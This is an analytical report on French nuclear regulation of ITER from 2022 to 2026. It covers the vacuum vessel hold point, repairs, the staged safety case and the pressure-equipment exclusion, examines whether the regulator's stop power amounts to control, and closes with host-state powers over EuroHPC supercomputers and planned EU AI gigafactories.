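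But ASN had good reason to ask for at least part of this work early. Requirement 174-07 still obliged the organisation to justify the design of all equipment important for safety before assembly. The maps determine the shielding, which determines much of the load, and ASN had made the 2014 release of the slab conditional on a check of that load. ASN could wait for a detailed estimate of the dose at each workstation, but it could hardly approve the support of a machine whose weight the organisation did not know. The 2017 concession was probably the weaker decision, because it separated documents that depend on each other.

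The opposite view is that ASN prevented the organisation from welding misshapen sectors into a vessel on a slab of unproven strength. The organisation's conduct makes this plausible. It had not reported the problems to ASN, had been slow to look for the cause, had described the errors to the public as limited, and was preparing to adjust its welding robots to them. The repairs would have been much worse if bad joints or cracked pipes had been found only after several welds.

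This argument is weakened because the organisation found the cracks with its own leak tests and chose to halt assembly before it had a second module to weld. It might have corrected the sectors without pressure from ASN, since it had a plan to repair them in the pit. ASN also did nothing to prevent the most visible wasted effort of 2022, the installation of a module that later had to be removed.

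ASN's intervention probably mattered most for the neutron budget, the shielding and the slab, where no leak test or measurement would have forced the organisation to stop. Without the hold point, the organisation could have completed the vessel before resolving these calculations, leaving the members to choose between expensive changes and a more limited machine. It is harder to credit ASN with saving the vessel sectors, because defects that emerged within ten months would have forced the organisation to stop anyway.

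The refusal could still cause a delay of its own. 24 Kanal reported in October 2026 that the organisation planned to place the last of the nine modules in mid-2027 and weld the sectors afterwards. If it submits its new file at the end of 2026 and ASNR takes a full year, ASNR will decide several months after the last module is in the pit. The hold point would then, for the first time, keep the organisation from work it was otherwise ready to do.

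## How the safety case was reworked between 2022 and 2026

After ASN's refusal, the ITER Organization had to repair faulty parts already on the site and find a way to demonstrate the safety of a machine whose design was still changing. It approached the safety demonstration partly by changing the experimental programme and partly by asking the regulator to drop a set of rules that the organization considered unsuitable for a fusion machine.

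### The repairs

The ITER organisation restructured itself in 2023. *Enjeux ITER* (Belpomo, 2026), a talk to suppliers by the manager of ITER's buildings programme, lists repairing the vessel sectors and keeping to cost and schedule among the aims. In July 2023, cranes lifted the module containing sector 6 back out of the pit. Dismantling it took about six months, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026).

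Workers corrected the misshapen sectors by adding weld metal to the bevels, the sloped edges where welders will join one sector to the next, and machining them back to shape. According to ITER's safety report for 2025, they had done this for every sector delivered since 2022 by the end of that year. The organisation planned to have the bevels of sector 2 and one side of sector 3 corrected at the factory, and the other side of sector 3 corrected on site. 24 Kanal reports that the three-year campaign ended in 2026.

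The cooling pipes needed a different material as well as new welds. Sözcü traces the chlorine that helped crack the pipes to the silver plating of the thermal shield. The organisation replaced them with stainless steel pipes without silver plating. It had some panels repaired and others made from scratch, and workers in India finished the panels for sectors 2 and 3 in 2025.

Assembly resumed in April 2025, when the organisation lowered the module containing sector 7 into the pit three weeks early. Sector 6 returned in June, three years after its first installation. Sector 5 followed in November, and sectors 8, 4 and 1 between January and July 2026.

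These repairs addressed only part of one of ASN's seven objections. Correct bevels make welding easier, but the organisation still has to prove that its inspection methods will find a dangerous flaw.

### The 2024 schedule and its cost

The organisation presented a new schedule, Baseline 2024, to the Council in June 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Council wanted to examine the schedule's cost and timing further before its next meeting in November. At that meeting, according to ITER (2024), the members endorsed the overall approach but asked for continued efforts to reduce risks and optimise costs.

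Research is now due to start with hydrogen plasmas in 2034, followed by deuterium plasmas in 2035. The magnets are to reach full energy in 2036, three years later than planned, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026). Operation with deuterium and tritium has moved from 2035 to 2039. The creation decree requires the first deuterium plasma by November 2037, so if that plasma slips by much more than two years, the organisation will need the government to amend the decree.

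Sözcü puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion. If the members split this as they split the construction cost, Europe would pay about €2.3 billion and each of the others about €455 million. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites an estimate of €22 billion for the whole project.

The organisation has since kept to the new plan. In July 2026 Belpomo reported a schedule index of 1.06 and a cost index of 1.12, meaning that the organisation had done 6 per cent more work than planned and had spent about 11 per cent less on it than budgeted. But the indices measure progress against the 2024 schedule, which already allowed for the repairs.

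### A safety case in stages

Under the new programme, the organisation proposes to make a separate safety case for each phase of ITER's operation, using measurements from one phase in the case for the next. It previously intended to demonstrate the safety of ITER's whole working life at once. The table combines the organisation's outline with slides by Becoulet, also of the ITER Organization.

| Phase | Start | Experiments | Importance for the safety case |
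|---|---|---|---|
| Start of research operation | 2034 | Hydrogen plasmas, then deuterium from 2035; full plasma current and magnetic field | The hydrogen plasmas are non-nuclear; the nuclear phase begins with deuterium |
| First deuterium-tritium phase | 2039 | Ten times as much fusion power as heating power, for 300 to 500 seconds | Neutron fluence stays at one hundredth of its end-of-life value |
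| Second deuterium-tritium phase | After the first | All the remaining goals | The safety case uses results from the first phase |

The most important change is the limit on neutrons in the first deuterium-tritium phase. If "end-of-life" refers to the licence's design value of 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre, the limit is 1% of that, or 0.003. At a neutron load of half a megawatt per square metre, that allows about 470 pulses of 400 seconds, compared with about 47,000 over the machine's life. Far less of the steel would become radioactive, so the organisation could calculate workers' doses with more confidence. It could also check its radiation maps against measurements before asking to run the machine harder.

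The weakness is that the organisation can divide the experiments into phases but not the building. If measurements in the 2040s show that the rooms around the machine need thicker shielding, workers would have to install it in a partly radioactive building, on a slab already carrying the finished machine. ASN took a similar risk in 2017, when it let the organisation postpone its dose estimates.

ASNR has not yet accepted the staged approach. Its report on 2025 describes the approach as a proposal and mentions discussions about the regulatory changes it would need. ASNR expects an overview of the design changes and their effect on each part of the project. The organisation was due to supply this in 2026, as part of an application to amend the 2013 decision that sets ITER's detailed requirements.

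The 2013 decision must be amended because it does not fit the new programme. It sets a hold point before a hydrogen-helium phase, but the organisation's outline of the new programme does not include one. It also ties one document deadline to that phase and another to the arrival of beryllium, which the organisation has since decided to remove from the machine's inner wall.

The ITER Organization will cover the wall with tungsten instead of beryllium. This almost eliminates beryllium's danger to workers and simplifies waste treatment. But tungsten that enters the plasma cools it, so the organisation has to add a system that coats the wall with boron, which traps oxygen and reduces the amount of tungsten entering the plasma. It also plans more powerful heating, which requires new buildings.

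### Why the vessel counted as pressure equipment

French law, following a European directive, has special rules for nuclear equipment that contains fluid under pressure. They come from experience with water-cooled fission reactors, where a steel vessel holds very hot water at high pressure and the main danger is that it bursts. ITER's vacuum vessel came under these rules because it will contain radioactive material and cooling water flows under pressure between its two walls.

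The designers sized the vessel mainly to withstand electromagnetic forces, because these strain it more than the water does. A plasma can collapse within a fraction of a second. Its magnetic field then disappears, which drives strong electric currents through the surrounding steel, and the field of ITER's magnets pushes on those currents. As an illustration, a current of 1 million amperes crossing a field of 5.3 tesla, the strength Becoulet gives for ITER, is subject to a force equal to the weight of about 540 tonnes on every metre of its path.

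Barabaschi made the classification a priority soon after he took office in 2022. The main practical issue was probably how large a flaw inspectors may leave in a weld, because he later singled out guidelines on maximum defect size as a benefit of the change. A limit derived from pressure vessels could force workers to redo welds that would be safe under ITER's loads, and each repair heats the steel and can distort it.

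The French environmental code excludes certain equipment from the pressure rules if pressure is not a significant factor in its design, a condition known as criterion "j". ITER (2025) set out its justification for applying the exclusion to the vessel in a document dated 3 March 2025. The organisation sent the document to the ecology ministry two days later, and the ministry passed the request to ASNR in June.

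ASNR then kept its expert analysis separate from its decision, as Parliament had asked when it merged ASN with IRSN. In September 2025 its pressure equipment directorate asked its safety experts to compare pressure loads with the other loads on the vessel. The experts gave their opinion in *Avis d’expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025). ASNR drafted a decision, the organisation replied that it had no comments, and the public had two weeks to respond. The commissioners adopted the decision on 14 April 2026, thirteen months after the original request.

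### What the decision of 14 April 2026 changed

In ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), the commissioners concluded that the pressure of the cooling water was small compared with the electromagnetic forces, but gave no figures in the decision itself. They did not object to applying criterion "j", so the vessel stopped being nuclear pressure equipment once the decision was published, and the special rules for such equipment no longer apply to it.

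The vessel remains a component that matters for safety under the general rules for French nuclear installations. ASNR still supervises its design, manufacture and operation, and the organisation still needs permission to assemble it. ASNR replaced the pressure rules with four sets of obligations.

Within twelve months of publication, so by about April 2027, the organisation must list the requirements that the vessel has to meet (its "defined requirements") and the parts to which each one applies. It must base them on recognised codes or standards, with additions for features peculiar to ITER, and include them in its answers under requirement 174-07. ASNR can therefore examine them before it decides whether to allow welding.

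An independent body must check manufacture, installation and repairs wherever these requirements apply. The organisation chooses the body and decides how often it checks, but the body must already have the regulator's approval to inspect nuclear pressure equipment. The inspectors may well be the same people as before, working to different criteria.

The organisation sets its own limit on acceptable flaws in the welds between sectors. The limit must reflect current technical practice and prevent sudden fracture. This gives the organisation more freedom than the old rules did, but ASNR can still refuse to release the hold point if it finds the limit too generous.

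At least twelve months before the first experiments, so by about 2033, the organisation must explain how it will inspect, maintain and repair the vessel. Because surrounding equipment will put much of the vessel out of reach, the organisation may inspect accessible "witness" areas and treat them as evidence about the rest. Belpomo told suppliers that the organisation had yet to defend this method before ASNR.

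ASNR also questioned the organisation's plans for bake-out, in which operators heat the empty vessel to drive gas and impurities out of its walls. The organisation had lowered the planned pressure and temperature. This probably helped its argument that pressure mattered little to the design, but a cooler vessel may be harder to clean. By the same twelve-month deadline, the organisation must analyse how the change affects ITER's performance and safety case.

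The organisation must also explain how it will manage the transition, because manufacturers made the sectors under the pressure rules but workers will weld them together under the new ones. ITER (2026) quoted Perrier, its head of safety and quality, as saying that his priority was now to define the new technical criteria and monitoring arrangements. According to ITER (2026), the Council welcomed the change in June and said it would save time and money, but gave no amounts.

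The decision is easy to defend on technical grounds, because rules designed to stop a vessel from bursting are poorly suited to one that mainly has to resist magnetic forces. It affected only one of ASN's earlier concerns, the quality of the vessel welds, and left the neutron budget, the shielding and the load on the slab unresolved.

### Assembly and the hold point in late 2026

The ITER Organization lowered the seventh vacuum vessel module, containing sector 9, into the pit on 25 and 26 November 2026. Voltgrid News reported this from the organisation's account. IT之家's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位* reported it from an article by the Chinese nuclear company CNNC, whose engineering consortium led the lift.

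This was the first module that had to fit between two others. The crew lowered it 14 centimetres further from the centre of the machine than its final position because the gap was wider there. The clearance on each side still fell to 48 millimetres, and the module swayed by 10 to 15 millimetres on the way down. Two modules remain, containing sectors 3 and 2. Jens Reich, who manages the assembly programme, expected to have both in the pit by early spring 2027, whereas other reports give the second quarter. The original target was December 2027.

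ASNR wrote in its report on 2025 that the organisation planned to apply again in 2026 for release of the hold point. Neither body is known to have announced an application by early December. The organisation may still have applied, since ASNR could receive a file months before it became public.

Until ASNR decides, the organisation may not weld one sector to another, but it can continue to install modules, move them into their final positions, prepare the edges for welding and connect the magnets. Workers connected the magnets of sectors 6 and 7 in December 2025. After sector 8 arrived, the organisation planned to push the module 140 millimetres towards the centre and join its coil structures to those of sector 7, according to ITER's *Vacuum vessel assembly* (2026). Workers have also welded small earthing supports inside sector 7.

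These activities make the looser reading of the hold point harder to justify. The organisation argued that assembly begins with the first step that is difficult to reverse. Lifting out a single module in 2023 was a major operation, and it would be harder now that the magnets are connected and the neighbouring modules are centimetres away.

A change in the welding sequence has postponed the conflict. The organisation originally planned to weld the sectors in groups of three but now intends to weld all nine at the same time, according to Becoulet. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the joining will begin only once every module is in place. The organisation could therefore keep assembling through 2025 and 2026 without the permission that ASN had refused.

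That advantage ends in 2027, when the last modules should be in place but the required year's notice may still be running. The organisation would spend some of the wait aligning the nine sectors, which it has to do before welding anyway. But finishing the modules early brings forward the date on which ASNR's review could hold up the whole project.

The two applications planned for 2026 also depend on each other. Decision 174-07 currently requires the organisation to justify the design of all equipment important for safety before it assembles the vessel. A staged safety case would presumably leave some of that justification for later. If ASNR examines the assembly file before it amends the 2013 decision, it will have to apply requirements that the organisation wants to change. If it amends the decision first, it will have to settle how much the organisation must prove before welding, which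 was the central disagreement in 2022.

### Whether the operator or the regulator gave way

The organisation changed more than ASNR did. It repaired the vessel and the thermal shield, replaced the wall material, and reduced its plans for the first tritium experiments. In October 2024 it reorganised its safety staff, partly so that its engineering teams would take more responsibility for safety and the authorities would receive better files on time. A separate section, reporting through the safety department, checks the teams' work. The organisation had other reasons for some of these changes. It would have had to repair the cracked pipes under any regulator, and it also presents the new research programme as a way to learn gradually how the machine behaves.

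ASNR made one clear concession when it excluded the vessel from the pressure rules, subject to conditions. It also tolerated the return of the modules to the pit. Neither step required it to weaken its safety objectives. Other regulators are also reconsidering rules written for fission. The American Nuclear Society reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed rule changes to prepare for licensing fusion machines.

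Belpomo lists "restored confidence" with ASNR among the project's achievements since 2023, in slides marked as not necessarily reflecting the organisation's views. In June 2026 the Council said that exchanges with ASNR continued to strengthen confidence in the proposed licensing approach. Both statements come from the project's side. Relations have clearly improved since 2022, but ASNR's report on 2025 was still critical, and ASNR has not said publicly that the organisation has met its main objections to the design.

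## What the power to stop ITER does and does not control

Between 2022 and 2026 the ITER Organization changed its machine, its experimental programme and the way it organises safety, partly to satisfy the French regulator. These changes do not necessarily mean that the regulator runs ITER, because an operator can obey safety law without taking orders about anything else. The regulator has stop power, which is the legal ability to forbid a step or suspend operation, but not to order what happens instead. Practical control is the ability to decide in fact what a facility does, who uses it and on what terms. The regulator would have this too if ITER's need for permission let it settle those matters.

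### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies a similar problem inside companies. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a boss and a subordinate both look into possible projects. The boss learns enough to pick the project she prefers with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to propose his favourite with probability e. If she has learned nothing, she approves his proposal, because it is probably worth something to her and a blind choice could be much worse. His project therefore goes ahead with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 20 per cent and e is 90 per cent, his choice goes ahead in 72 per cent of cases, although she has formal authority in all of them.

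The ITER Council resembles the boss Aghion and Tirole describe, because it meets rarely and relies on the Director-General's proposals. They add that a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors must agree unanimously before they can intervene, as ITER's seven members must on the largest questions. The Director-General and his staff probably have more influence over ITER than the Agreement suggests.

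The regulator also knows less about the machine than the organisation does, but this matters less because it only has to say yes or no. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her, but not which one. She can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A hold point works the same way. ASN could see that the organisation had not finished designing the shielding without knowing how thick it should be.

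The boss in the footnote can do this only if she can verify what the subordinate shows her. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from hers also withholds information, because a better-informed boss overrules him more often. There are signs of this at ITER. ASN complained that the organisation had not told it about the problems with the vessel welds. In a 2022 interview with atw, *ITER is a First of a Kind research facility*, the new Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, named transparency with the regulator as something the project had to work on. Claessens (2021) alleged in *A Preliminary Report to the European Commission* that the organisation silenced or dismissed employees who spoke openly about the reactor's problems. He is a critic of the management and relied partly on private conversations with staff, so his report is weaker evidence than Barabaschi's remark.

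Aghion and Tirole also compare prior approval with an arrangement in which the subordinate may start without approval and the boss may stop him later at some loss. If stopping him would cause a large loss, she does it only when she also expects a large loss from letting him continue. This is a reason to expect the regulator to use hold points more readily than suspension orders. For the same reason, the assembly hold point becomes weaker as modules fill the pit.

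### Residual rights of control

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every situation. A contract can give someone specific rights over an asset, but the owner keeps the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide everything the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer and later wants more. If the contract does not mention a further print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one.

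Ownership in this sense can coexist with strong rights for others. Grossman and Hart mention a firm that needs its lenders' permission to sell a machine used as collateral. The lenders can block the sale, but they don't decide what the machine produces. The French regulator's position is similar, although it can block far more. At ITER the residual rights belong to the Council. The Agreement, as published by the IAEA, ends its list of Council powers with "such other powers as may be necessary to fulfill the purpose" of the organisation. The members must agree unanimously to use these powers.

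However, the regulator can write new requirements when an unforeseen problem arises, as it did when it set conditions for the vacuum vessel in April 2026. Within safety, it therefore has something like a residual right of its own. Safety covers more at ITER than at many laboratories, because the same quantities matter to the physicists and to the regulator. For example, the number of neutrons determines both how much the physicists can learn from the machine and how radioactive it becomes.

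### Who decides what at ITER

The table applies the distinction to seven kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who decides under the ITER Agreement | Whether the regulator has affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The treaty sets the purpose, and changing it needs ratification by every party | Not the purpose, but its demands helped to change the order of the experiments |
| Budget | The Council sets the total unanimously and adopts annual budgets by consensus or weighted vote | Indirectly, through the cost of studies, design changes and delay |
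| Staff | The Council decides the main management structure and the number of staff, and appoints senior staff; the Director-General appoints the rest | It has pressed for better safety organisation and supervision, but does not choose people |
| Design | The treaty refers to a general design from an earlier joint study; the Council may adopt further technical documents | Strongly: it set design values and refused to accept an unfinished design |
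| Timing | The Director-General prepares the project plan and the Council approves it | It can block individual steps, but has probably delayed little welding so far |
| Research results | The organisation must publish them within a reasonable time and license its inventions to all members on equal terms | No known effect |
| Ending the project | All parties can agree to end it early; otherwise it expires in 2042 unless the Council unanimously extends it | No known effect; only the French government could order permanent closure |

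The regulator has come closest to influencing ITER's goals through the experimental programme, though the target of 500 megawatts has not changed. According to ASN's report on 2023, the staged plan would place a hold point after the first fusion experiments at reduced power, before the machine moved to the power levels it was built to reach. This would give the regulator another chance to refuse permission to proceed, at the moment when the members most want to continue.

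The effect on the budget is harder to measure. In the news report *International fusion energy project faces delays, says chief* (2023), Barabaschi said the new timetable would include changes both to contain the expected cost overrun and to meet the French regulator's requirements. No published account separates what the members paid to satisfy the regulator from what they paid for repairs the machine needed anyway.

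The regulator's role in staffing is mostly to comment on how the organisation works. ASN's *Hearing of the Director General of ITER* records that it took note of organisational changes and asked for closer supervision of the Domestic Agencies, which supply the components. The organisation later reorganised its safety staff, as ASN presumably wanted. Making staff redundant in July 2026 was the organisation's own decision. Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a protest by representatives of European Commission and Domestic Agency staff, was sent to Barabaschi and to the head of the European delegation to the Council. ASNR could ask how job cuts affect safety, but it has no general say over who works at ITER.

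Access to research results is the clearest example of something the regulator's power to stop ITER does not control. Members receive free licences to the organisation's inventions for publicly funded fusion research, and the organisation must offer commercial licences on equal terms. These rights continue after a member withdraws or the Agreement ends. The French regulator's access to safety files does not give France better access to the results than Japan or India. The Agreement also requires members to share confidential know-how in their components with the organisation when regulators require it for safety, so a supplier cannot easily use trade secrets to avoid questions.

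When the experiments end, the organisation will hand the site and the dismantling fund to France, and its own responsibilities will end unless the two agree otherwise. Euratom must share the information from the dismantling with the other members, but France keeps the inventions it makes during that work. At the handover the site will be a radioactive building that France has to dismantle, so taking it over is more of a burden than a benefit.

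### The case that stop power amounts to control

The regulator's requirements limit what the physicists can do. The design value for neutron fluence caps the number of high-power pulses over the machine's life unless the regulator agrees to raise that value. ASN's 2022 objections also led the organisation to rethink its programme, although the defective components and the unrealistic schedule would have required a new plan anyway.

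The members have no practical alternative to the French site. No second ITER exists, and the Agreement fixes the headquarters at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, so moving it would require every party to ratify an amendment. Grossman and Hart show that when people have made investments that are worth little outside a relationship, whoever can refuse the next step can demand a larger share of the benefits. For example, a printer who owns the press can charge a publisher more for extra copies the publisher needs. By 2026 the members had spent years and billions of euros on a machine that could run only with French permission.

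The cost of delay is another strong incentive for ITER to accept a demand it considers excessive instead of contesting it for a year. Sözcü attributed an extra €5 billion to the latest delay, which pushed back the deuterium-tritium experiments by four years. That comes to roughly €100 million a month, although part of the sum probably paid for repairs. ITER also works to keep the regulator's goodwill. In *The ITER Project*, Barabaschi (2025) listed "recovery of trust" with the regulator beside the repair of components in his account of the project's turnaround.

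### The case that it does not

The regulator can reject a proposal, but the organisation decides what to propose next. In 2022 ASN left it to the organisation to reconcile the limits on workers' exposure with the strength of the building, and the organisation responded with a staged safety case and a different programme of experiments. In its report on 2023, ASN wrote that it was "not opposed" to proceeding by steps, but warned of a significant industrial risk that the organisation would build the machine and then be unable to demonstrate the safety of the later experiments. A body that controlled ITER could have chosen another approach to avoid that risk. ASN left the risk with the organisation and its members. According to the report on 2024, the regulator (which had by then become ASNR) was still waiting for firm proposals before it took a position.

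The law also allows the regulator to refuse permission only to protect safety, health and the environment. It could not lawfully refuse in order to win contracts for French companies or more experimental time for French physicists, and the organisation could challenge such a refusal before the Conseil d'État. This weakens the comparison with the printer, who can use his right to refuse to get money. The regulator can use its right only to get more safety measures, or at least more safety documentation.

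These legal limits work less well against a regulator that hides its motives. A judge would find it hard to tell an excessive technical demand from a cautious one, and requirement 174-07 leaves the organisation waiting if the regulator never answers. A regulator that wanted to obstruct ITER for political reasons could probably do so for a year or two before a court or an arbitrator intervened. It still could not direct the experiments or keep the results for France, but it might extract a concession if the members understood what would end the delay.

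On the evidence so far, the regulator does not have practical control over ITER. It strongly influences the design, and may strongly influence the schedule once the last modules are in the pit. The members still decide what the machine is for, who works on it and who receives the results. French limits have also left room for those choices. The creation decree caps fusion power well above the members' target, but a cap of 100 megawatts would have defeated ITER's purpose even if the site stayed open. The members' control therefore depends on the French authorities using their powers only for safety, and so on who directs the regulator.

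### Whether France directs the regulator

ASNR (2026) describes itself as acting on behalf of the State, but the government cannot instruct its commissioners, so the regulator's decisions can differ from what the government wants, as they did over ITER. France and Euratom wanted the project to succeed, and the treaty's annex on site support requires the host to help the organisation with licensing and safety management. According to Grammatico-Vidal, the government also had a High Representative who coordinated its work for ITER, a post Bernard Bigot held from 2007. In 2022, ASN addressed its refusal to Bigot, who was by then ITER's Director-General.

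ASN therefore refused a former representative of its own government, and the refusal hurt a project in which France had invested heavily. A regulator that served the government's interests would have had good reason to be lenient. But the refusal does not rule out a different bias. An international organisation has no voters and supplies no electricity, so ASN may have found it easier to refuse ITER than a large French operator.

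On 2 February 2022, eight days after the refusal, ASN gave the CEA more time to remove stored material from INB 72, another nuclear installation. Sortir du nucléaire (2022), a newsletter from an anti-nuclear network, reproduces ASN's explanation that the new delay did not call the installation's safety case into question and was compatible with its later dismantling. ASN had given ITER extra time in 2015 for a similar reason. In 2022 ITER's safety case itself was incomplete, which explains the different result without favouritism.

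The Jules Horowitz Reactor, a research reactor that the CEA is building near ITER, is a less comfortable comparison. It is also years late, and in September 2023 the CEA asked for the reactor's decree to allow commissioning as late as October 2037, 28 years after the government authorised it. In the same report that described ITER's difficulties, ASN praised the rigour of the CEA's construction work and its handling of the main defects. The CEA may simply have managed its defects better, since ASN had criticised ITER for analysing the vessel errors late. But these assessments are too short to show whether ASN applied the same standard to both projects.

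EDF, the national electricity company, has faced much larger disruption than ITER. WordDisk's *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, an online encyclopaedia article, describes checks that followed the discovery of excess carbon in steel parts from the Le Creusot forge. In October 2016, 20 of the country's 58 reactors were offline. The article is a weak source, and some of those reactors may have been down for ordinary maintenance. Still, a shutdown on anything like this scale makes it unlikely that the regulator spares French industry.

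### Signs of political pressure

The publicly documented pressure on the regulator concerns France's own power reactors. The government presented its bill to merge ASN and IRSN as a way to help revive the nuclear industry. ANCCLI (2024), the national association of local information commissions, observed that the government had taken several steps towards this revival "dans une relative discrétion" (with relative discretion). A National Assembly committee deleted the article creating ASNR, according to the Assembly's report on the bill, but Parliament later approved the merger. Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, asks whether the reform was a step back for democracy after 20 years of growing openness to citizens.

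The appointment of ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, was also contested, as the Assemblée nationale's record of his hearing shows. Abadie, who had spent his career in industry and government, replied that he had the necessary distance because he came from neither ASN nor IRSN and had played no part in the reform. Soon afterwards he had to explain to Parliament's technology office how the new body would work without a budget for 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale, the office considered it essential to avoid any interruption in safety oversight. Politicians decide the regulator's budget even though they cannot instruct it.

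Confidence in the system has not collapsed. In June 2026, ANCCLI joined the regulator, ASNR, and the national committee on nuclear transparency, HCTISN, in issuing *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026). The statement marks two decades of the nuclear safety act and commends the French model of transparency and independence. ANCCLI's signature is more informative than ASNR's, because ASNR was praising its own system.

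No minister is known to have pressed the regulator to release ITER's hold point or to keep it in place. The ministry left ASNR to make the 2026 decision to exclude the vessel from the pressure rules, though the exclusion might look like a political favour. But private pressure would be hard to detect, and a government that wanted ITER to succeed could have encouraged a compromise without ordering one.

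The other members have not publicly complained about French licensing either. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER project reaches licensing milestone but concerns over schedule remain* reports that their worry at a 2012 Council meeting was late manufacturing, including that of the vacuum vessel. World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline* reports that Barabaschi did not mention the regulator when he explained the delays to a conference in 2023. The nearest thing to a complaint came in 2026, when the Council welcomed the vessel decision and implied that the earlier rules had caused delay and expense. Council statements are a poor guide to private opinion, because the members draft them with Euratom, the Host Party.

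The terms of two of ASNR's five commissioners end on 9 December 2026 (ASNR, 2025). The President of the Republic chose one of them and the president of the National Assembly chose the other. If the ITER Organization applies at the end of 2026 for permission to weld the vessel and the review takes a year, their successors will help decide.

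## The powers a host state would have over a multinational AI compute site

A multinational AI compute site would hold tens of thousands of specialised chips but, unlike ITER, little that is dangerous in itself. Its generators, batteries and cooling plant would carry ordinary industrial risks, while the serious risks would come from what people compute there. Most of a host state's existing law would therefore cover the building and its supplies, not the computing done inside.

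### The EuroHPC supercomputers

The nearest existing case is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body based in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with participating states. Its 2021 founding regulation requires every machine to be in a participating EU member state. EuroHPC JU owns the largest machines outright and shares ownership of the mid-range ones with the authorities of the host country or group of countries. A "hosting entity", such as a national computing centre, operates each machine.

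EuroHPC JU signs a hosting agreement with the entity that will host the machine before it starts buying it. The agreement obliges the entity to give users access, provide an agreed quality of service, and protect personal data and trade secrets. The entity must also have its costs and users' computing time audited and report on them every January. The host country, or the group that hosts jointly, must cover the costs the EU does not pay. The regulation's list of topics for the agreement does not restrict the host's planning, energy or criminal law.

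EU law governs the agreement, and the host's national law fills the gaps. Disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whereas France and the ITER Organization would have to agree on a procedure before they could arbitrate a dispute.

The EU's share of computing time on EuroHPC JU machines is proportional to what it pays, up to 50 per cent on the largest machines and 35 per cent on the mid-range ones. The host country or group receives the rest, so a state that hosts alone can have at least half of a machine's time in return for paying at least half of its cost. Hosting ITER, by contrast, gives France no larger share of the results. If the EU needs a machine for an emergency or for its security and defence, EuroHPC JU's executive director must grant it direct access. The regulation does not give the host this right.

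The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities, which also applies to EuroHPC JU, exempts EU premises from search and requisition and forbids measures of constraint against EU property unless the Court of Justice authorises them. A host state could therefore not simply seize a supercomputer that EuroHPC JU owns. But the hosting entity is an ordinary legal person under national law and probably has no such protection. The host state's authorities could, for example, stop the machine by closing the entity's building after a fire inspection.

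### The planned AI gigafactories

In January 2026 the member states extended the scheme to much larger sites through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). It defines an AI gigafactory as a facility able to handle the whole life cycle of very large AI models, from development to large-scale use. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for four medium-sized and three large sites, and estimate the cost of each at €4–5 billion or more. Each medium-sized site must eventually have the computing power of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each large site at least 100,000. JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the current programme, has the power of about 24,000.

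Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a deadline of 30 December 2026 for the large sites and early 2027 as the expected date for the European Commission to announce awards.

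The gigafactories resemble ITER less than the supercomputers do. A consortium, usually led by companies, will build, finance and operate each site, and the public authorities will be customers. The regulation would have let the EU pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years. In the tender, EuroHPC JU and the states instead commit to buying computing time over five years. If EuroHPC JU owns none of the chips, its immunity does not protect them from the host state.

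The public share of the computing may also be modest. In the first phase of a large site, the EU pays €200 million and the participating states at least match it. Bidders will set the price of computing time, but at an assumed €2 per chip-hour, €400 million would buy 200 million hours. That is about 11 per cent of the roughly 1.75 billion hours that the minimum of 40,000 chips could supply over five years. The consortium would sell the rest. If a state wants the whole machine for a large training run, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

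The states' role in choosing a site is limited too. In a Q&A note issued before the call, EuroHPC JU explained that a member state must commit in advance to fund any site selected on its territory but has no part in evaluating or selecting the bids. A state could not restrict its commitment to projects in a single country, because this would suggest that it was steering money to particular bidders. The separation is less complete than the note suggests, because the participating states sit on EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which makes the award. El Derecho also reports that the Spanish government belongs to a consortium that is bidding. If that bid wins, Spain will be a shareholder and a customer, and will also issue the site's permits.

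Once a site is running, a public governance body supervises it. The Commission and the states that fund the site sit on this body. The consortium manages the site, but it needs the body's prior approval in three cases:

- access agreements with entities from non-EU countries that raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security;
- major changes in ownership, control or financial structure, including moving critical assets out of the EU;
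- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

This gives the funding states, acting jointly, a say over who uses the site and what it is for, which the French regulator lacks at ITER. The regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to the hosting agreement, so a host would have its own veto only if that agreement gave it one.

User screening covers the whole site, including capacity that a large American cloud company might rent and resell. EuroHPC JU exempts such companies from some of the conditions meant to keep data and operations under EU control, but critical operations of the site itself must stay in the EU under European staff. A company from outside the EU faces restrictions when it joins a consortium, but these should not normally apply if its country has signed a cooperation agreement with the EU.

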